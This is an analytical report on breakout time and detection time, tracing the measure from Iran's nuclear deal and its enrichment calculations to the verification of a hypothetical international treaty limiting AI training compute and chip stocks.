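# Breakout time and detection time as measures of an AI agreement's value

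## Background: nuclear breakout time and computing power in AI

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need to reach a defined dangerous capability once it starts to violate the agreement. The measure comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, where it became the main public yardstick for the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Researchers who study how states might limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty have since borrowed it. Such a treaty protects its parties only if they can find cheating and stop it before the cheater has what the treaty forbids. The researchers therefore compare breakout time with detection time, which runs from the first forbidden act to a finding that the other parties accept as proof, and response time, which runs from that finding until a countermeasure takes effect. No treaty limiting the training of AI systems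 is in force, and Iran remains the best-documented case of negotiators building an agreement around a breakout figure.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

In nuclear policy, breakout time has the narrower meaning of the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. That amount is called a significant quantity, a unit that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, uses to plan its inspections. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that fuels a nuclear explosion, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is "highly enriched" at 20% or more and usually called "weapon-grade" at 90%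 or more. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%.

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) wrongly attributes a 4 kg figure for plutonium to the IAEA. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that this smaller figure comes from the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore adds that if the IAEA halved its own value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and that any change becomes a political dispute among its members because the agency is chronically short of money. The threshold underlying every breakout estimate is therefore partly an administrative choice, and nuclear-armed states have built warheads with less material than that.

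The agency pairs these quantities with deadlines. In the 2001 edition of the glossary the IAEA set its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor,
- three months for such material inside irradiated fuel,
- one year for low-enriched and natural uranium, which a state would have to process further.

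The deadlines follow from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency puts this at 7 to 10 days for material already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for irradiated fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days for metal, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still arrive too late. The agency may accept longer deadlines in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists. All these planning figures differ from the time inspectors would actually take to establish a violation.

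### How analysts calculate Iran's breakout time

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and the estimate is at heart a division:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

The size and enrichment level of the stockpile determine the numerator, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges determine the denominator. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration compares these four inputs to sliders, since negotiators can allow a larger stockpile and hold breakout time steady by removing centrifuges.

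The numerator has a standard formula. To make P kilograms of product at concentration p from F kilograms of feed at concentration f, leaving W kilograms of waste at concentration w, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

In a 2021 analysis for the Washington Institute, a think tank, Simon Henderson used a spreadsheet that the physicist Richard Garwin built for this calculation to show how much the result depends on the starting material. The first three figures in the second column below come from that analysis and are for waste at 0.4% uranium-235, and the fourth comes from the formula. The third column scales these figures to one significant quantity, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The last column divides the third by the output of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, the number the 2015 deal let Iran run, at 1 SWU a year each.

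| Enrichment of the feed | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 5,060 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 170.42 | about 4,730 | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 63.29 | about 1,760 | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | about 4.4 | about 120 | 9 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed while enrichment is still low. A state with a stock at just under 20% has done about 90% of the work of reaching weapon grade, so a stockpile is in effect stored enrichment work. These breakout times assume flawless operation and enough feed for a whole bomb. The second assumption matters a good deal, because one significant quantity takes roughly a tonne of feed at around 3.67%.

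Shortly before the nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated breakout times from Iran's actual inventory in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Iran then had about 9,000 working first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges. Breakout with these would have taken six to seven months starting from natural uranium, or three months starting from Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%. Switching on another 9,000 idle IR-1s would have cut the time to about three months from natural uranium and four to six weeks from the enriched stock.

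The same method explains the breakout time of about twelve months that the Obama administration gave for the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The deal held Iran to 5,060 enriching IR-1s for ten years. For fifteen years it also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the centrifuges. That stockpile would cover only about a quarter of a significant quantity, and Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. The total enrichment work comes to about 3,900 SWU. At the 0.75 to 1 SWU a year that Heinonen gives for an IR-1, it would take between nine and twelve and a half months, not counting time to rearrange the machines. The US director of national intelligence gave a figure similar to the administration's in January 2019, when Iran was still complying.

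Breakout estimates are less exact than they look. For a rumoured deal with 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas, Heinonen calculated seven to eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks Iran's programme, got a full year for 6,000 machines and the same stock, according to a 2015 critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), another US think tank. The difference of 500 centrifuges cannot explain that gap, which most likely comes from assumptions that don't appear in the headline numbers: how well the machines run, how many break, how much material is wasted, and how quickly engineers can reconfigure the machines for higher enrichment.

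Two deals can also start with the same breakout time but differ in how easily a state can shorten it. The FPRI critique makes this point about stockpile caps. A state with many centrifuges and a low stockpile cap must keep shipping out or converting the material it produces. If it stops, perhaps claiming an accident at the conversion plant, its breakout time shrinks before anyone can prove bad faith. Under a tight cap on centrifuges, the state would have to install more of them to shorten its breakout time, which is harder to explain away. The critique makes a similar objection to disconnecting and storing centrifuges. North Korea had reversed comparable measures faster than anyone expected, and analysts could not find a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo.

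Negotiators wanted a breakout time of a year to allow for detecting a violation and responding to it. Heinonen treats the breakout time a deal should guarantee as the sum of detection time and what he calls action time. If Iran cheated openly, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst and their board to act one or two weeks later. If Iran tried to hide it, laboratory analysis of environmental samples and a second round to confirm the results would take at least three months, leaving other governments three or four months to respond.

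### The estimate from 2013 to late 2026

Before the interim agreement of November 2013, most assessments put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The Defense One article puts it at "weeks", and John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said about two months. Breakout time was this short mainly because Iran had roughly 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted that stock. The 2015 deal then lengthened breakout time to about a year.

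The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one at a time, telling the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it was running more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. In his 2021 analysis Henderson described a then-hypothetical case in which 6,000 SWU a year of enrichment capacity, fed with uranium enriched to 19.75%, would produce one significant quantity a month.

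Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, and had about 440 kg at that level when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities by the IAEA's definition, which counts anything above 20% as usable in a weapon. Iran still had to enrich it to 90% to meet the usual definition of breakout, but little work remained, as the last row of the table shows. Even the small number of centrifuges that the 2015 deal permitted could have finished enough for one bomb in days.

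As of late November 2026, nobody outside Iran can calculate a breakout time with any confidence. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. Inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), and its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

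The denominator, Iran's enrichment capacity, is no clearer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful* (2026) reports that Grossi said in October he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites. But Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the IAEA does not know. Satellite analysts are also watching a new fortified complex in the mountains between Isfahan and Natanz, whose purpose is unclear but which they do not exclude being nuclear, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *American institute spots a fortified Iranian underground facility under rapid construction* (2026). If Iran has no working centrifuges, it must build or recover some before it can enrich further. The table's last row applies if it has a few hundred good centrifuges in a tunnel and can reach its stock of 60% enriched uranium.

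The most recent official figures reported in the press cover the time needed to build a bomb as well as to produce the material for it. In May 2026, Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme* (2026) cited sources who said that before June 2025 US agencies had put this time at three to six months, and afterwards at nine months to a year. The second estimate was broadly unchanged after two months of renewed war from February 2026, and Reuters suggests that a real setback may require destroying or removing the remaining stock. The estimate of nine months to a year is not comparable to the twelve months of the 2015 deal, which covers only the time to produce the material.

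### What nuclear specialists object to

The oldest complaint about breakout time is that people confuse having the material for a weapon with having the weapon. A state with 25 kg of uranium-235 as a gas must still convert it to a solid, make the metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a delivery system. Former US officials have put this work at about a year; a leaked assessment for Israel's defence minister in 2020 gave six months for the material and two years for the bomb. Kelsey Davenport, lead author of the 2020 Arms Control Association analysis, argues that leaving these steps out makes the danger look more immediate than it is and can serve to justify a military strike. Watching the material is still worthwhile because producing it is the hardest and most visible stage. The later work is easier to hide, so a government that let a state finish the first stage would have much poorer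 information about the second.

Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association proposed that analysts also consider "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible nuclear arsenal (Thielmann 2014). A state with one untested device would have to either test it and have none left or trust a design that might fail. According to the FPRI critique, North Korea's first two tests failed, so even enough material for three bombs would be a gamble for Iran. Building more bombs takes more material and time, which increases the chance that someone notices.

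People who agree on this point draw opposite conclusions from it. Davenport and Thielmann conclude that the longer effective time leaves room for diplomacy. The FPRI critique argues that the Obama administration's public case for a weak deal drew on the mistaken belief that Iran was eight weeks from a weapon, which made Iran look too close to having one to be pushed far back. It holds that other governments still had time to deny Iran any real chance of a successful breakout. Choosing an endpoint was therefore a policy decision as well as a measurement decision, and each side had an interest in it.

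Another objection is that the standard calculation assumes Iran would openly use its declared plants. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* acknowledges that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, which nuclear writers call "sneak-out". A dash at the main plant at Natanz would invite bombing within weeks. If the agencies were right, breakout time describes the path Iran was less likely to take, and the deal protected against sneak-out mainly through inspection rights and monitoring of the supply of parts and uranium.

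Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent, so a shorter breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build a bomb. Estimates normally assume the worst case, in which the state uses all its centrifuges and uranium to make a bomb from the first day. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell by at least half, yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran was not doing the key work of designing a weapon. Davenport interprets Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal as open, easily reversed steps to press for sanctions relief.

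The strongest objection is that extra months may not be worth much. The FPRI critique observes that bombing the enrichment plants would take a few weeks, so a year helps only if the other parties expect to talk a state out of a breakout it has already begun. The critique calls that unlikely for Iran and suggests that a short window, with force as the only possible response, might deter better. This argument deserves some weight, but it relies on a government being ready to strike at short notice on evidence it has had little time to check, and a longer window would allow more time for checking.

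None of these critics wants to abandon the measure. Davenport calls the limit on breakout time a critical benefit of the 2015 deal, and the FPRI critique grants that, other things being equal, more time to act is better than less. Much of what the calculation omits also doesn't affect a comparison between deals. If building the weapon takes a year after the material is ready, it takes a year under either deal, so a deal with twelve months of breakout time still allows more time to act than one with three. The ranking becomes unreliable when the deals differ in something the formula ignores, such as access to undeclared sites or how quickly a cap can erode. Negotiations over Iran have still focused on the inputs to the breakout calculation. In October 2026, US Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, according to Murphy (2026) in *The status of Iran's uranium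 enrichment programme*.

### Computing power and the training of AI systems

Computation is the closest equivalent in AI to separative work. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random, and the model is useless until it is trained. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months, over trillions of fragments of text. The result is a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference.

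One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is that this total equals six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments, because for each fragment, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model produces its output and four when the chips work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers now use substantial further computation after this first stage, for instance to have the model practise tasks and reward it for success, and a treaty would have to specify whether that counts.

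AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022 and that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100e. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, and large training runs depend on both. The compute stock of a party, or of the world, is all the AI chips it has installed.

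The time a training run takes is again a division:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of H100e × 10¹⁵ per second × share of that speed achieved)

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and reaching 40% of their nominal speed is reasonable. At that rate, 10,000 H100e finish the run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days, and 1,000 H100e finish it in just under six months. The number of chips corresponds to the number of centrifuges in the nuclear case, and chip speed corresponds to centrifuge efficiency.

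AI breakout time also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which has no good counterpart in the Iranian calculation. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it improves as researchers find better methods. If a new method halves the computation required, a developer can reach the same capability in half the time without installing more chips. The nuclear equivalent would be a significant quantity that shrank from year to year.

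Proposals for limiting AI by agreement commonly rely on two rules. The first caps training compute by forbidding any party to carry out a training run above a stated number of FLOP without permission. The second requires the parties to count chips, by declaring where their large stocks are and letting others check. Chips are easier to track than weights and algorithms, which are information and fit on a memory stick. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and thousands of them together need a building with a conspicuous supply of electricity.

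A party to such an agreement would presumably keep many of its chips to run existing models and do other lawful work, much as Iran kept centrifuges to make reactor fuel. In both cases, the same machines can also be used for prohibited work. If the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a party with 10,000 H100e could exceed the cap in three days. That would be a violation, but it would not necessarily produce a dangerous capability. If such a capability required a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need more than nine months to reach it.

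## Defining breakout for an AI agreement

The basic test of whether an AI agreement protects a party is that breakout takes longer than detection and response together:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

If other governments need eight months to prove that a country is cheating and four months to stop it, they will succeed only if the country needs more than a year to reach the capability. Subtracting the response time from the breakout time gives the response window, which is how long inspectors have to prove the cheating. With a breakout time of 15 months and a response time of four, the window is 11 months, so a finding in month 12 comes too late.

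*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of this test in an economic model of two rival countries that pause AI development. If the pause has a fixed end date, the compliant country will resume work on that date whether or not it has detected cheating. Gan therefore asks whether the cheater can catch up before the compliant country detects the cheating and responds, or before the pause ends, whichever comes first.

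### The effective-verification standard

The test comes from a standard that US governments applied to nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The best-known version is by Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan. It defines verification as effective if a government can find any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) applies much the same standard to New START, the US-Russian treaty of that year.

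The standard allows for some undetected cheating. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal assumes that no agreement is 100% verifiable and gives three tests for a treaty: whether a government's means of detection can outdo a violator's means of hiding, whether the treaty meets the country's needs given the other side's record and the consequences of a violation, and whether the country can reverse the damage in time. According to Gan, a 1989 US government assessment of START, the nuclear treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, similarly separated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. In an AI agreement, these tasks correspond to detection time, the choice of dangerous capability, and response time.

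The words "militarily significant" made the standard much easier to meet. *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association analysis, argued that because both countries would keep large retaliatory forces, only large-scale cheating would matter, and inspectors would easily detect it. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted in 1992 that the US Joint Staff had repeatedly judged that gaps in monitoring posed a low military risk. For New START, a State Department report quoted in The Washington Times (2010) made the same case and added that the United States could load many more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers if Russia cheated. The United States therefore had most of its response in place before any violation.

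An AI agreement would probably have a smaller safety margin than a nuclear arms agreement. One hidden training run could be the entire violation, and the closest equivalent to spare warheads is a compliant party's ability to restart its own development. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a significant violation. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, governments argue about this internally, and disputes over verification often hide disputes over whether to have arms control at all.

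### Where the clock starts and stops

A hypothetical country has joined an agreement capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and in month 0 its leaders decide to cheat. In month 4 they start moving chips out of a declared data centre, and in month 10 a hidden site with 30,000 H100e begins a forbidden run. At 40% of their nominal speed, these chips perform about 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the run passes the cap after one day and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in month 13. After two more months of refinement, the model overtakes the best model of a rival that has kept to the agreement. In month 19 it passes a test for the capability the parties most wanted to prevent, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. By month 25 the country has a lead that its rival considers decisive.

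Apart from the length of the run, these dates are invented. They give twelve possible breakout times for the same project, in months:

| Clock starts at | 10²⁶ FLOP | Overtaking the rival | Tested capability | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to cheat | 13 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| First diverted chip | 9 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Start of the forbidden run | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 |

Suppose the other parties prove the violation in month 12 and need four months to halt the project. Whether the agreement passes then depends on which end point defines breakout. Halting the project in month 16 is too late if the end point is the compute threshold or overtaking, but soon enough if it is the tested capability or a decisive lead.

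The starting point changes every number in the table but not the result, provided that breakout time and detection time are measured from the same point. Using different starting points produces false reassurance. For example, an analyst might measure breakout to overtaking from the first diverted chip (11 months) but detection from the start of the run (two months). The response would then arrive a month after the rival has lost its lead, but the analyst would add four months for the response to the two for detection, get six, and conclude that there were five months to spare.

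The first forbidden act is the most practical starting point, since outsiders can rarely tell when a secret decision was made. Which act comes first depends on the agreement. If the parties must declare their chips, the violation begins in month 4. If the agreement only caps training, the violation begins in month 10, and inspectors who discovered the hidden site in month 8 would have found nothing illegal. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* says more generally that verifiers must be able to tell whether an action they detect is permitted. A duty to declare chips may not slow the cheater at all, but it adds six months in which discovering the site would prove a violation.

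Detection time ends later than the first suspicion of a violation. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgment about whether a party is complying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests why that judgment can come long after the data. National intelligence agencies may already know about a secret nuclear site, but other governments have reason to distrust a rival's secret sources. An IAEA investigation can give the finding international credibility.

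Detection time also depends on the standard of proof. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify compliance, without proving that the state is building a weapon. Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that a refusal to admit inspectors would itself end the detection period. This would shorten detection time only if governments were willing to act on the refusal.

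### Choosing the dangerous capability

A compute threshold is the easiest end point to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. But a FLOP count is only a proxy for danger, and Baker notes that a threshold would need updating as algorithms become more efficient.

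A tested capability is closer to what the parties fear. Baker's examples include a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level on an objective benchmark of cyberattack skill. But a covert project will not submit its model for testing, so other governments would have to estimate from outside when the model would reach that level. Even with access to the model, they might disagree about the result. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers have difficulty directly verifying many properties of their models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No existing method for inspecting a model gives evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

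Using overtaking as the end point suits a party that mainly fears falling behind, and Gan's main example does this. Gan acknowledges that it may exaggerate the loss. A follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Overtaking also fails as a measure when two countries have stopped at the same level, because any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, before any inspector could detect it.

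Defining breakout as a decisive lead avoids that problem but requires a strategic judgment about how many months of progress are decisive. For equal rivals, Gan tries values from six to 18 months, and the estimated breakout time at the start of the pause is whichever value is assumed.

The end point also determines which responses would work. A party that fears its rival's advantage may be able to restore the balance by resuming its own development. If it fears the capability itself, for example because people could lose control of the system, resuming development would make things worse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the main risks as threats to all of humanity, not only to the states that develop AI. For an agreement meant to address those risks, a tested capability seems the right end point, with a compute threshold set well below it to give inspectors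 something to measure.

### Leads, catch-up time and latency

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI usually give a raw lead. Finke puts the US lead at around seven months, which means China's best models are about as capable as US models were seven months earlier. China would not necessarily catch up in seven months if the United States stopped.

Gan shows how much the raw lead and the catch-up time can differ. In the main example, Gan assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to be true, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress must come from methods that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The catch-up time can also be shorter than the raw lead. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader,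 and gains nothing from the leader's methods, catches up in 4.4 months.

Catch-up time equals breakout time only when the cheating party is behind and breakout is measured to the point where it overtakes the leader. A leading party has nobody to catch up with, but it could still break out toward a dangerous capability. A trailing party might need to go well beyond the leader to reach such a capability, as the imagined country did between months 15 and 19.

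Latency is the existing ability to build something, whether or not anyone intends to. A country with many chips, experienced researchers and trained models has high latency even if it complies fully. More latency generally means a shorter breakout time. Latency can also grow while the raw lead stays the same, because both parties may keep installing chips during a pause.

### Open and covert breakout

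Hiding the project slowed the imagined country down. Suppose its declared data centres hold 300,000 H100e, ten times as many as the hidden site. If it used them openly, it could skip the ten months of preparation and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Inspectors already at those sites might notice almost immediately, but the other parties would have only days to respond. Response time is therefore the main concern in open breakout, whereas detection time matters most when the breakout is covert. An agreement has to work against both, since a cheater can choose whichever route is more likely to succeed.

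Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material at declared sites. It has no comparable routine for undeclared sites and depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. Before governments strengthened the system in response to Iraq's secret programme of the early 1990s, inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. In every known case, the programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon. The violators' slow progress probably made up for slow detection, and Iraq came close to succeeding.

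Some violations would fall between the two routes. A country could secretly run forbidden training in a declared data centre while reporting that the chips were serving customers. It could move as fast as in an open breakout for as long as inspectors believed its records.

### Hard cases

A party may have kept its strongest model from before the agreement. If that model already has the dangerous capability, breakout takes only as long as loading a file onto enough chips, and no inspection schedule can catch it in time. If the model falls short, it still shortens breakout, as a stock of partly enriched uranium does. For example, if the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training and the old model has already had 5 × 10²⁵, the hidden site could finish in 48 days instead of 96, provided that further training on the old model works as well as starting again.

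Arms control has dealt with retained weapons before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, and possession became illegal after 1988. The Foreign Service Journal recounts that the United States learned only in 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had violated it. Copies of a model's weights are harder to count than large objects like missiles, and an agreement that covers only new training does not forbid keeping a copy.

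Theft gives the violator a similar head start. A country that steals a model has trained nothing, so it never breaks out if breakout is defined by a compute threshold, but it may break out on the day the copy works if breakout is defined by a tested capability. How much the thief gains depends on where the other parties stopped development. If they stopped short of the dangerous capability, the thief saves the time needed to catch up but must still develop the model further. If one of them already holds a dangerous model, the security of that file matters more than any limit on training. An agreement should therefore define breakout as obtaining the capability by any means, and forbid theft and secret transfer.

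Open withdrawal does not need to be detected, because the party announces it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to leave if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision, as the former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, and withdrawal clauses usually require notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on how fast companies build data centres. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. The recommendation addresses a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and the parties need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it.

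Four months may suit that purpose, which is to protect the parties against an outsider. But the parties that remain also need to know whether they could respond to one that leaves. The departing party could prepare during the notice period and start training the day after it ends. In the imagined case, the others would have four months and ten days before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP, or ten days if it ignored the notice period.

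A party that stays just under the limit poses a different problem, because there is no violation from which to start measuring time. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap on training compute, because developers will have better data and methods. If methods became a hundred times as efficient, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that once took 10²⁶. The timing test does not cover this case, because it measures protection against cheating, and here the cap fails even if every party complies. The parties would have to lower the cap over time or limit capability directly.

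### What passing or failing is worth

An agreement that fails the test can still be useful. The imagined country took 13 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in secret, although its declared chips could have done so in ten days. The agreement caused that delay even if nobody discovered the project. It also forced the country to hide buildings, falsify records and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. Baker points out that compulsory reporting forces a cheater to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove.

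Inspections can also deter cheating even if they don't reliably catch it in time. In *Getting Out of the Starting Block*, Graybeal (1989) describes the purpose of effective verification as deterring significant violations. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time is enough to deter one at the start of the pause, because the cheater would lose so much if caught. A government that worries about a reckless or badly informed rival would want a much higher chance of detecting a breakout in time.

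Baker identifies three effects of weak monitoring: parties have less to fear if they cheat, they have more reason to cheat first in case others do, and the others are less likely to stop them. The timing test directly measures only the last of these. It also leaves out a benefit noted by the Arms Control Association, that verification can calm military planners who would otherwise prepare for the worst.

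Passing the test does not guarantee that anyone will act. Edward Ifft, a former US arms control negotiator, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If governments spend the time they have to respond arguing, the response time in the calculation was too short. A cheater may also go ahead because it expects governments to argue, even though they have time to stop it.

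Detection time also varies. Inspectors might find one hidden project in three months and miss another for two years. Even if the average detection time is eight months, well within an 11-month breakout window, a substantial share of attempts can still succeed. A useful estimate would therefore give, for each route a cheater might use, the probability that detection and response together take less time than breakout.

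## How the stock of chips sets breakout time

To break out by training a new model, a party has to get enough chips running together, carry out the training run, and then refine and test the result. Breakout time is the sum of these steps:

breakout time = set-up time + FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved) + time for later training and testing

Set-up time runs from the first forbidden act to the start of the main training run. In that time, the party obtains or diverts chips, finds a building and a power supply, connects the machines and does small trial runs. A party that switches a working data centre to forbidden training needs almost no set-up time.

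The middle term is the training time, which shortens as better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed. The chips reach a larger share of their peak speed when they sit in one place with fast connections than when they have to exchange data between distant sites.

After the main run, developers train the model further on particular tasks and check whether it can do what they wanted. Extra chips shorten the main run in proportion, but they do much less to shorten the trial runs before it or the work after it, because much of that work has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, argue that a developer that wants a much larger model has to work up to it through smaller experiments, and suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

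### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability takes a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve only 40% of that speed during the run. The run then takes about 350 million chip-hours, however many chips share the work. Dividing by the number of chips gives the training time in hours.

| Chips (H100e) | Training time | Comparable real stock |
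|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4 years | a tenth of the largest AI data centre of September 2024 |
| 100,000 | 145 days | all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2023 |
| 500,000 | 29 days | somewhat more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024 |
| 1.5 million | 10 days | somewhat less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 |

The comparisons use estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e of computing power available at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The largest single site in September 2024 was xAI's newly built Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has since doubled every seven months.

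The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP stands in for the computation a dangerous capability needs, which nobody knows. It was Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025, and developers have probably passed it since. Any error in the figure changes the calculated breakout time in proportion. If a run the size of GPT-4's were enough, which Berg and Ho put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 chips could finish it in two months. If the capability needed a hundred times the stand-in figure, 1.5 million chips would take more than two and a half years.

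The other inputs are also uncertain, though they matter less. If a party had to spread its chips over many sites and achieved only 20% of their speed, every training time in the table would double. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so training with 8-bit numbers would halve the times in the table, and 100,000 chips would need about 72 days. Berg and Ho assume in their own calculation that developers will use the 8-bit format.

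### How many chips exist

The usual figure for the world's stock of AI chips is 20 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of all the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit or waiting for installation, and Epoch AI puts the stock in operation at 16 million H100e, assuming a three-month delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than four million H100e, so an agreement that counted only the chips of well-known AI developers would miss most of the stock. A government attempting an open breakout could requisition the rest.

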